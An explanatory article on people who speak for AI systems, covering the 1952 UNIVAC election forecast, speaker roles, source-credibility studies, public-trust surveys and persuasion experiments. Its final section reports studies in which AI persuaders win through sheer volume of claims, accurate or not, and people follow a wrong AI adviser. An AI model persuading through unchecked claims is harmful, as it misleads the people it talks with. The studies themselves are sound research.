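# Human spokespeople for powerful AI systems: credibility, manipulation and who may speak for the system

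## What does it mean for a person to speak for an AI system?

Human spokespeople for AI systems are people who deliver, adapt or vouch for what such a system tells the public. Examples include a doctor who passes on a program's advice to a patient, a community leader who explains a chatbot's guidance in his congregation's language, and an official who announces a model's forecast. The general term for them is intermediary. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use with the public. Sometimes one company is both. The use of intermediaries raises practical questions that are much older than present-day AI: whether people accept a system's messages more readily from a person, whether somebody can use that readiness to manipulate them, who has the authority to say what the system means, and who is responsible when the message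 is wrong.

### Election night, 1952

On 4 November 1952, the American television network CBS used UNIVAC, a computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. The computer's program compared early returns with past voting and projected the swing onto places that had not yet reported. UNIVAC was not an AI system in today's sense, but CBS advertised it as an "electronic brain". *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012) describes how the reporter Charles Collingwood sat at a mock-up console in the New York studio while the machine was in Philadelphia.

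Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, reconstructed election night from the complete broadcast footage and the participants' papers. Early in the evening, with 3,398,745 votes counted, UNIVAC printed a forecast of 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson, at odds of 100 to 1 or better. The final count was 442 to 89. But the Remington Rand team in Philadelphia did not believe the forecast. The pre-election polls had pointed to a close race, the team was exhausted, and nobody had had time to test the whole procedure on earlier elections. They looked for a programming error, found none, and then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to areas without returns.

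Viewers saw their first forecast at about 10:30 p.m., and it gave Eisenhower 314 electoral votes to 217. An hour later UNIVAC's forecast was 270 to 261, with odds of only eight to seven, when nearly every other report showed Eisenhower far ahead. Shortly before midnight the odds went back to 100 to 1. The participants gave conflicting accounts of which change to the program produced which figure. At about 12:30 a.m. Arthur Draper, a Remington Rand executive, explained on air that there had been an earlier forecast that the audience never saw. "We just plain didn't believe it," he said. He added that "we should have had nerve enough to believe the machine in the first place."

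No document settles who held the forecast back. One page of the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 4th* says the newscasters did, while Bochannek, a curator at the same museum, says it is unclear whether CBS or Remington Rand did. The evidence Chinoy assembled points to Remington Rand. None of the accounts from Philadelphia suggests that anyone told CBS about the first forecast, and Collingwood's visible frustration on air is consistent with his waiting for a result without knowing that one existed.

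The decision to withhold the forecast was defensible given what the team knew. They had an untested program and a startling result, and some of their data was bad, including the Massachusetts vote counts, which were wrong all night. The problem was that viewers heard figures under UNIVAC's name and could not tell that people had stopped one forecast and tampered with the method behind later ones.

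Draper's confession also deserves some suspicion, because he worked for the company that sold the machine, and a story in which the computer was right and the humans lost their nerve was good for sales. The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024) attributes the story's survival to a Remington Rand publicity campaign. Chinoy found that the story makes the machine look better than it should. The forecast is usually said to have appeared at 8:30 p.m., but the tally on CBS did not pass three million votes until shortly before 9:15, and by then reporters without computers were already seeing an Eisenhower sweep. The *Hartford Courant* had called Connecticut for him at 7:40. The audience therefore depended on Remington Rand's people both for the forecasts and for the later account of what had happened to them.

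### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the ordinary idea of "the speaker" into three roles, which help separate the parts people play when someone speaks for an AI system. The animator utters the words, the author chose them, and the principal is the one whose position they express. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, also calls the animator the "sounding box" and describes the author as the "entity" responsible for constructing the sentences.

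The EMCA Wiki, a reference work on the study of conversation, points out that one person usually fills all three roles in everyday talk. When a presidential press secretary reads out a speechwriter's text, the secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the president is the principal. Listeners have no trouble with this because they know how a press secretary's job works.

Suppose a nurse reads a patient an AI system's advice to halve the dose of a blood-pressure tablet for a week. The system is a large language model, a program that composes text in reply to what people type into it. The nurse is the animator, and the model is the author, since nobody at the hospital chose the words. Goodwin's "entity" can include a program, even if a program does not choose anything in the way a person does. What matters to the patient is that the nurse did not compose the advice.

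The principal is harder to identify. The hospital is one candidate, because it put the system on the ward and patients would reasonably take the advice as the hospital's own. The developer is another, because it trained the model and so shaped how cautious the advice on medicines would be. It may also be that nobody has taken a position on this particular dose. The hospital may have approved the system in general without any doctor checking the sentence the nurse is reading.

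The patient sees only the nurse speaking. Unless told otherwise, she will assume that the nurse means what she says or is passing on a doctor's instruction. Disclosure, which means telling the audience that an AI system produced or shaped the words, reveals the author but not the principal. A patient who hears "the computer suggests halving the dose" still does not know whether anyone at the hospital agrees with the suggestion.

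Speakers can also exploit the split between voicing a claim and owning it. The Open University's teaching material on interviews examines how Martin Bashir questioned Diana, Princess of Wales. He attributed sensitive claims to "some newspapers" or "press reports", so he could raise them without presenting them as his own. A nurse who says "the system recommends" can do the same. She may use those words to label the advice honestly or to distance herself from advice she doubts.

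### Relays, translators and guarantors

Intermediaries differ in how much they may change the message and in what they stand to lose by delivering it. A relay repeats the system's words unchanged and so is only an animator. The relay has a small stake, because people tend to remember who gave them bad advice. The purest relay is the echoborg, a person who holds a conversation by speaking words determined by a computer program.

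A cultural translator adapts the message to a community's language, customs and concerns. The nurse becomes one if she explains the halved dose in the patient's first language and ties it to the meals of a fasting month. She may change the wording, examples, order and emphasis, which makes her a co-author, but she may not change what the patient is advised to do. It can be hard to tell whether she has adapted the message or altered it, for example when she leaves out a warning because it would frighten the patient. She risks her standing in the community, which will blame her if she brings in something harmful, and with the deployer, which may object that she departed from the text.

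A guarantor stakes their own judgement on a message being right, even if they change none of its wording. A doctor who reads the advice, checks it against the patient's chart and says "I agree with this" has become a principal, whoever or whatever wrote it. The doctor's professional reputation now depends on the advice. A guarantor must be free to refuse, because an endorsement the doctor could not withhold gives the patient no information.

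These roles describe what people do more than kinds of people, and one person can shift between them, as Collingwood did on election night. He acted as a translator when he told viewers that the reels of metallic tape looked "kind of like candy mints", although he was describing the machine and not yet translating a message. On the radio he was a careful relay, passing on the eight-to-seven forecast with the words "I merely quote this to you as Univac's prediction." An hour later, on television, he was moving towards the guarantor's role when he said, "Now I've got a lot of faith in this machine." A viewer had little chance of telling these roles apart. The team in Philadelphia used a guarantor's power of refusal on the first forecast, then changed the substance and left UNIVAC's name on the result, which neither a relay nor a translator may do.

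The roles can also be reversed, with an artificial face delivering words that people wrote. A synthetic newsreader that voices a newsroom's script is the animator, and the journalists are the authors. Albania's AI minister, Diella, raises the same question of whose words the public is hearing. In these cases the human principal gains whatever credibility the audience gives machines, perhaps for being impartial, whereas a human spokesperson lends an AI system the credibility given to people.

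### Source credibility

A human intermediary lends an AI system source credibility, which is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be. Expertise is about whether the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness is about whether he or she will honestly say what he or she knows. A speaker can have one without the other, as with a brilliant lobbyist or an honest neighbour who has never studied medicine.

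The classic experiment is reported in Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on current questions: whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had one version arguing yes and another arguing no. Under each text, the experimenters printed the name of a source that students generally trusted or one they generally distrusted. The submarine article, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their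 opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and four weeks later.

Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse. When an article carried a trusted name, students moved towards its conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted name. The name affected whether students accepted the argument but not how well they learned the facts, with about four in five quiz answers correct either way.

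The gap varied a good deal by topic. It was 36 points on submarines, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. The sample was small and consisted entirely of Yale undergraduates. A Macmillan textbook of psychology presents the study as evidence about sources who are both expert and trustworthy, the two parts of credibility, but Hovland and Weiss asked the students only about trustworthiness. Oppenheimer differed from *Pravda* in knowledge of atomic physics as well as in honesty, and the experiment does not show which of the two moved the readers.

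After four weeks the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect". They proposed that readers still remembered some of the argument but no longer thought of who had made it, so they stopped discounting it because of its source.

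The hope behind human intermediaries is that people who would reject sound advice from an AI system they distrust may listen to the same advice from a person they trust. Public health research gives this hope some support. *Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a systematic review of 61 studies, found that who delivered a message influenced people's intention to get vaccinated more consistently than how the message was framed, and that experts and general practitioners were the key sources. However, people who intend to get vaccinated may not do so. Hovland and Weiss also pointed out that without a neutral source for comparison, they could not tell whether trusted sources had made messages more persuasive or distrusted sources had made them less so. If distrust explains the difference, an intermediary should help most where people are hostile to the system,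 and may add little where they have no strong feelings about it.

People may trust an intermediary for reasons unrelated to their ability to judge an AI system's output. Patients trust a nurse because she has looked after them, keeps their secrets and knows how to dress a wound, but none of that shows that she can tell good advice from bad when a language model produces it. In the Yale experiment, the experimenters wrote the articles and attributed them to people and publications that had not vouched for them. Each trusted name appeared under the argument for a proposition in some booklets and under the argument against it in others. Students agreed more readily when the named source was one they trusted, but this could not have reflected any checking by the source.

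Time does not reliably correct the mistake either. The Illinois News Bureau reports work by the psychologist Dolores Albarracín and two colleagues on a reversed sleeper effect, in which weak arguments from a credible source can gain influence later if people paid attention to the source rather than the arguments. A patient who takes the halved dose because she trusts the nurse is in roughly that position. Her trust is good evidence about the advice only if the nurse has some way of noticing when the system is wrong and is free to say so.

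## Whom does the public trust to talk about AI, and how much does a trusted messenger change?

The case for human intermediaries starts from the idea that people distrust AI and its makers more than they distrust potential spokespeople. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 support this for the United States, Britain and Germany, but much less for Brazil and China. Whether a trusted messenger changes what people do is a separate question, and this section's evidence on it comes from experiments on health screening, travel and vaccination.

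### Trust in AI and its makers

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Concern has risen sharply from 37% in 2021, as Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*. Yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) show that almost all of this rise happened in one year, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and that concern has barely changed since.

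Concern about AI is different from distrust of it, since a person can worry about losing her job to AI and still believe what a chatbot tells her. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, 23% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, while 64% had not much or none. In Britain, a YouGov survey of December 2025 found that 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. Both questions are about letting AI decide things, which takes more trust than believing what it says.

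Most US adults also doubt that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 59% had little or no confidence in them to do so. The share was the same in 2024, but it has since risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

Company leaders would start from a weak position as spokespeople, at least with young adults. Lahiri reports a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent industry leaders to act responsibly. TechSpot adds that the respondents were all aged 18 to 34. A majority distrusted each leader, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. About three quarters distrusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, yet Anthropic came 15th in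 a ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible brands, which Axios (2026) published with the Harris Poll. The two polls asked different people different questions, but a company with a good reputation evidently can't assume that people will trust its chief executive.

People's stated views of AI are also a poor guide to whether they use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and that 20% used them for medical advice. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society, although younger people use it more. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026* for the commercial pollster Morning Consult, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising. If distrust does not keep people away from chatbots, a messenger who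 reduces distrust may not change their behaviour much either.

### Whom people say they would believe

The most detailed figures on possible messengers come from Edelman, a public relations firm that has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to win trust. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports Edelman's online survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated on a nine-point scale how much they trusted various groups to "tell you the truth about generative AI" (AI that produces text, images and the like), and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. The table gives the percentage who trusted each group and, in the last row, the percentage who trusted AI itself.

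| | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like oneself | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Independent scientists and experts on AI | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| The chief executive of one's own employer | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Scientists and experts at AI companies | 43 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 87 |
| Technology journalists | 40 | 40 | 41 | 55 | 84 |
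| Chief executives in general | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Government regulators | 25 | 36 | 33 | 44 | not asked |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |
| AI itself | 32 | 36 | 39 | 67 | 87 |

Edelman headed its summary of these results "Speak Through Peers". The results support that advice only on honesty, because the question did not cover expertise. Americans may well think that their friends would not lie to them about AI without thinking that their friends understand it. A company that followed Edelman's advice would recruit the messengers people consider most honest, but those messengers might not spot errors in what they passed on.

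Scientists lose some trust when they work for an AI company. Americans trusted independent experts ten points more than company experts, and the gap was 13 points in Britain, though there was none in China. Fortune (2024), reporting on an earlier Edelman survey, had already described the problem. People trust scientists partly because they see them as independent of money and politics, so a company that enlists them risks undermining the perceived independence it hopes to benefit from.

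In the US, 50% of survey respondents trusted the head of their own organisation on generative AI, but only 27% trusted chief executives in general. Familiarity and a reluctance to criticise one's boss in a survey may each explain some of the difference. Employees have reason to be cautious, because an employer who recommends an AI system may be planning to use it to cut jobs.

Trust in officials is low in every country where Edelman asked about them, and it changes with the party in power. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. An official who reassures one party's supporters about an AI system may therefore put off the other's.

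Edelman did not ask about doctors or clergy, and evidence about religious leaders is indirect. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, a partisan opinion column, cites an NBC News poll of registered voters in which Pope Leo had a net favourability of +34 and AI had −20. The poll measured how much voters liked the Pope, not whether they would believe him about a language model. He is also unlikely to agree to speak for an AI system, since *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists papal warnings among the signs of public anxiety about AI. Trusted people have their own views and may use their credibility to argue against the system.

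In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices included private firms, the US government and two kinds of partnership, but the most common answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as giving no opinion, but it could equally be a considered rejection of every option, and the survey cannot distinguish the two. The question was also about who should run the systems, and people might accept a messenger they would not put in charge.

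### What messengers have changed in practice

Experiments outside AI have measured what people did after hearing from a particular messenger, which is stronger evidence than poll answers. One of the largest effects comes from Oakland, California. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets to visit a free clinic. The 637 who came were randomly assigned to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men could choose which services to have: a flu vaccination and checks of body mass index, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol.

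The men first selected services on a tablet that displayed their doctor's photograph, and at this stage the doctor's race made little difference. They then met the doctor and could change their minds. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were more likely to accept each service. They were about 47% more likely to take the diabetes test and 72% more likely to take the cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample.

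The study measured actual take-up. Seeing a photograph of a doctor of the same race, the first stage, had almost no effect, but talking with him in the second stage had a large one. Alsan and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to better communication, and the men did talk more to Black doctors about their other health problems. The study used only a few doctors, so some of the difference may come from their individual skills. Even so, the result suggests that an intermediary who can talk with people is more effective than a well-liked face on an advertisement.

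Messages that reach millions of people have much smaller effects on each of them. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Breza and colleagues ran a Facebook campaign of short videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home because of COVID-19 (*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, 2021). The campaign reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas. The researchers randomly assigned counties to high or low intensity, and showed the videos in 75% of postal areas in high-intensity counties and 25% in low-intensity counties.

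Phone location data showed that people in high-intensity counties cut the distance they travelled in the three days before each holiday by about one percentage point more than people in low-intensity counties. The study found no effect on the share who left home on the holiday itself, which was one of its main outcomes. Recorded infections afterwards were 3.5% lower in the postal areas that received the videos than in those that did not (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%).

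A one-point change can matter when it applies to a whole population. But every video came from a doctor or nurse, and no group saw the same appeal from an actor or a politician. The trial therefore measures the campaign's effect but doesn't show how much of it was due to the messengers.

In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson (2019) compared messengers in 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana. They recruited a few residents of each village to spread word of monthly immunisation camps for children. They chose these people at random in some villages, and in others they recruited people whom residents had named as good at spreading information. The number of children vaccinated each month was 22% higher in villages with nominated messengers than in those with randomly chosen ones.

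In another group of villages, the researchers recruited people whom residents had named as trusted. This had no statistically clear advantage over choosing people at random. The estimate was imprecise, so trust may still help, but the result goes against the assumption that the most trusted person is automatically the best messenger. A separate experiment in Karnataka also counts against that assumption, because villagers nominated as good at spreading information brought in more responses to a phone raffle than village elders did.

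Reach probably mattered more than trust in these villages because the news was simple. A parent who hears that a camp is open on Tuesday can go and look. Trust should matter more when people cannot check the message themselves, as in Oakland, where the men had to decide whether a blood test was worth having.

### Why these results may not carry over to AI

A doctor who recommends a flu vaccine is trained to assess the judgement she passes on. The vaccine doesn't change from dose to dose within a season. Researchers have tested flu vaccines in trials, regulators have reviewed the data, and she can read the results and watch for side effects in her own patients. People who follow her advice because they trust her are indirectly relying on all of that.

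The doctor has much less evidence to rely on when she recommends an AI system. A language model composes a new answer each time, which can depend on how the patient words the question, and the developer may replace the model with a new version. She can check a single answer in her own field, such as a change of dose, against the patient's chart. But she cannot work out from a few good answers how often the system will be wrong over thousands of conversations, and she may not have access to tests that measure this. A trial would help, but its results would apply to the version and the kinds of question that the researchers tested.

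Patients may not notice when a doctor moves from a subject she understands to one she does not. The consultant Josh Leibner argues in *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution* that trust in one area does not automatically establish trust in another. This is sensible advice on whom to trust, but a patient used to doing what the doctor says may not think to apply it.

A doctor's endorsement of an AI system also covers more than her endorsement of a medical test. A man in Oakland who accepted a cholesterol test on his doctor's word agreed to one procedure, with the doctor in the room. A patient who accepts an AI system on his doctor's word may go home and ask it about his medicines, marriage or savings, and the doctor will have considered few of those uses when she recommended it.

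Expert endorsement can also fail to persuade the public. An opinion article in IPS Journal compares AI with genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought such food was safe, yet the share of Americans who agreed fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020. The article argues that most people cannot evaluate the evidence on a technology, so they judge the institutions that develop, sell and regulate it. These figures don't establish why agreement fell, but if the argument is right, a trusted doctor may persuade her patients to use an AI system while doing little to reduce their distrust of the company behind it.

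The experiments' findings apply best to messages that an intermediary or the audience can check. A well-connected neighbour could spread the news that a clinic offers an AI translation service as effectively as the villagers in Haryana spread news of the camps. But her standing would not qualify her to tell people whether the service translates medical advice accurately. For that, she would need to know both languages and have compared a good number of translations with the originals.

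## Do people accept an AI's advice more readily when a person stands behind it?

People tend to rate advice, particularly medical advice, more highly when they think a person wrote it. The difference is smaller, and often undetectable, when researchers measure how far the advice changes people's opinions. It is harder to say whether an intermediary makes people more likely to act on an AI system's advice, because most experiments recorded ratings, opinions or intentions rather than actions.

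A patient can believe an AI system's advice without trusting the system or acting on the advice. Suppose a nurse reads a woman an AI system's advice to halve her dose of blood-pressure tablets. She may rate the system as untrustworthy, yet come to believe that her dose is too high, and then keep taking the full dose because changing it frightens her. A researcher would conclude that the advice had failed if they measured only her trust, but that it had worked if they measured only her belief. Asking her what she would do would give a better indication of her behaviour, but the researcher would need to count her tablets to find out what she did.

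Experiments also differ in what they compare. Some researchers give everyone the same text and change only the named author, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Others compare an AI working alone with an AI that assists a professional, or ask whether people will choose an AI that a professional recommends. Contests between AI and human persuaders test whether an AI needs a person's help to change minds at all.

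### The same words under a human or an AI label

People rate medical advice lower when it is attributed to AI, even if a doctor is also named as a source. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 participants read about patients seeking medical advice. Everyone read the same advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor and an AI together. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI than when the label named only a doctor.

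The joint label comes closest to a doctor standing behind an AI's advice, so the result suggests that a doctor's name does not cancel out distrust of the machine. The name may still help a little, because the comparison was with a doctor working without AI. A hospital that has already decided to use an AI system needs to know whether the joint label does better than the AI's name alone.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. In an online survey, they showed 142 people health information from professionals or a large language model, and labelled some of each as the other's work. Participants trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, but they also trusted any text more when the label named a professional. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. A nurse who put her name to a model's text would gain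 trust from both effects, but she would mislead her patients if she let them think she had written it.

Professionals may also prefer advice they believe comes from a person. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians did no better than chance at guessing whether an expert or an AI had written a piece of psychological advice, yet they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigned labels would provide, because the clinicians formed their own beliefs about authorship and may have credited experts with whichever answers they already liked.

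The content of advice can matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), participants found advice from a licensed nurse more credible and more worth taking than advice from either of two AI sources, but the difference was modest. Whether the advice was intuitive made more difference. Participants found counterintuitive advice less credible from all three sources, especially when the risk was high. If an AI tells a patient with high blood pressure to halve her dose, the advice is both unexpected and high-risk, and a nurse might help her more by explaining the reason than by vouching for the AI.

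Experiments that measure opinions have found that labels have much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

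Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points more under the human label than under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points in favour of the human label to 0.80 in favour of the AI label). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so these results were not due to people ignoring the labels.

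The null result from Gallegos and colleagues has limits. When they excluded people who had not believed their label, the human advantage grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose policies on which few people hold firm views and collected the data in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI. The data are therefore compatible with a small advantage for human authors but not a large one.

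*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found a similar pattern in conversation. The study randomly assigned 200 Hebrew speakers to exchange views with a person or a bot on questions such as a tax on fatty food, and told them which it would be. People changed 23.6% of their answers after talking with a person on Telegram and 19.2% after talking with the bot. When they only read a paragraph their partner had written, the figures were 21.2% and 18.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, with 50 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The human partners were also ordinary participants with no special standing.

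Temple donations give some evidence of whether people act differently when the speaker is human. Jackson, Shariff and colleagues (2023) compared robot preachers with human ones. The Medical Republic's *Gimme that old time human-mediated religion* reports that 80% of visitors who saw the human preacher at a Buddhist temple donated, against 68% of those who saw the robot. The researchers had not assigned these visitors at random, so they ran a second study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned 239 people to a human or a robot. The robot's audience again gave less and was less willing to pass on the sermon's message. *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* reports that people rated the robots somewhat less credible than the humans, at 3.12 against 3.51 on a five-point scale.

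A robot differs from a priest in body and voice as well as name, so Jackson and colleagues also tested the label alone. They gave 274 American Christians a sermon to read online and told half of them that an AI program had written it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that this group found the sermon less credible because they thought an AI was less able to think or feel like a human. Religion may be a special case. A congregation expects a preacher to believe the sermon, or in Goffman's terms to be its principal as well as its animator, while a patient who needs a clinic's opening hours has no such expectation of whoever provides them.

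### When a professional uses or recommends the AI

*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) is the best-known support for putting a doctor beside an AI. In its experiments, participants were less likely to use a health service from an AI than the same service from a comparable human. Longoni and colleagues traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will take less account of a patient's particular circumstances. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. A doctor was not the only remedy, because presenting the AI's care as personalised also removed the resistance.

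Even when no doctor stood behind a medical AI, a large enough lead in accuracy could outweigh people's preference for a human provider. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed with critics that participants preferred the AI when it was more accurate, and said they had never claimed otherwise. In one of the original experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Whether the provider was human influenced their choices most, followed closely by accuracy, while price mattered much less.

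The doctor's role in these experiments is less clear. The 2019 abstract describes an AI that supports a doctor's decision, while the 2020 reply describes human oversight of the AI's decisions. In the first arrangement, the patient trusts a doctor who consults a computer, whereas in the second the patient relies on the computer and trusts the doctor to catch its mistakes. Bonezzi told NYU Stern, his business school, that companies would need physicians to verify and endorse what medical AI recommends, which is closer to the second arrangement. Patients may prefer the first. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025) describes interviews with ten Danish patients who accepted AI in general practice as long as it supported their doctor and did not replace her.

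This difference might also explain why a doctor's involvement removed the resistance in 2019 but did not make advice as well received as a doctor's own in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. If patients care about who makes the decision, a label naming both a doctor and an AI may not reassure them. But the two projects also differed in date, task and technology, any of which could explain the different results.

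Doctors can also lose credibility by association with AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor based only on a description. Depending on the version, the description said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI. Every mention of AI lowered the doctor's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points with no mention of AI to 3.32 for administrative use, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment.

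The drops are modest, and patients may judge a doctor they have known for years more generously than a stranger in a survey. But a doctor who lends her credibility to an AI system may lose some of the trust that made her endorsement valuable. Even administrative use, which does not change the medical advice, reduced trust in the doctor nearly as much as the other uses did.

When a doctor recommends an AI, she usually gives a reason, for example that it is more accurate than a specialist. Patients who agree may be following her or the evidence she cites. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) used a design that can separate such influences in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. Across 2,675 responses, they independently varied eight details of a written case, including whether the illness was leukaemia or sleep apnoea and whether the AI had proved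 more accurate than a human. However, respondents were choosing a diagnosis for an imagined illness, which takes less courage than choosing one for their own.

### AI against human persuaders

Evidence from written conversations suggests that an AI system can persuade people without a human's help, so its developer may not have to depend on intermediaries. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

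The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them returned for a second round after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, in points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

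| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

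The fourth experiment measured action, though with little at stake. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Both effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

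The experiments are limited evidence about intermediaries because participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and their human partners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor who messages her own patients. In Oakland, men accepted blood tests after meeting a doctor in person, which is very different from a text conversation with a debater.

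An experiment using questions with right and wrong answers shows that people will follow an AI's advice even when they recognise that it comes from an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 263 people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. They weren't told which they were talking to, but 94% of those with an AI adviser correctly identified it afterwards. Those with an AI adviser also rated it as more reliable than other participants rated their human advisers, the reverse of the pattern in medicine.

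The human advisers were ordinary people, many of whom knew little about the topics they were arguing. An expert, such as a physics teacher, might have done better. Still, agreement with the AI was already at 83% on the first question on which adviser and participant disagreed, before the AI had a track record. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that people start out wary of AI and need a person to reassure them.

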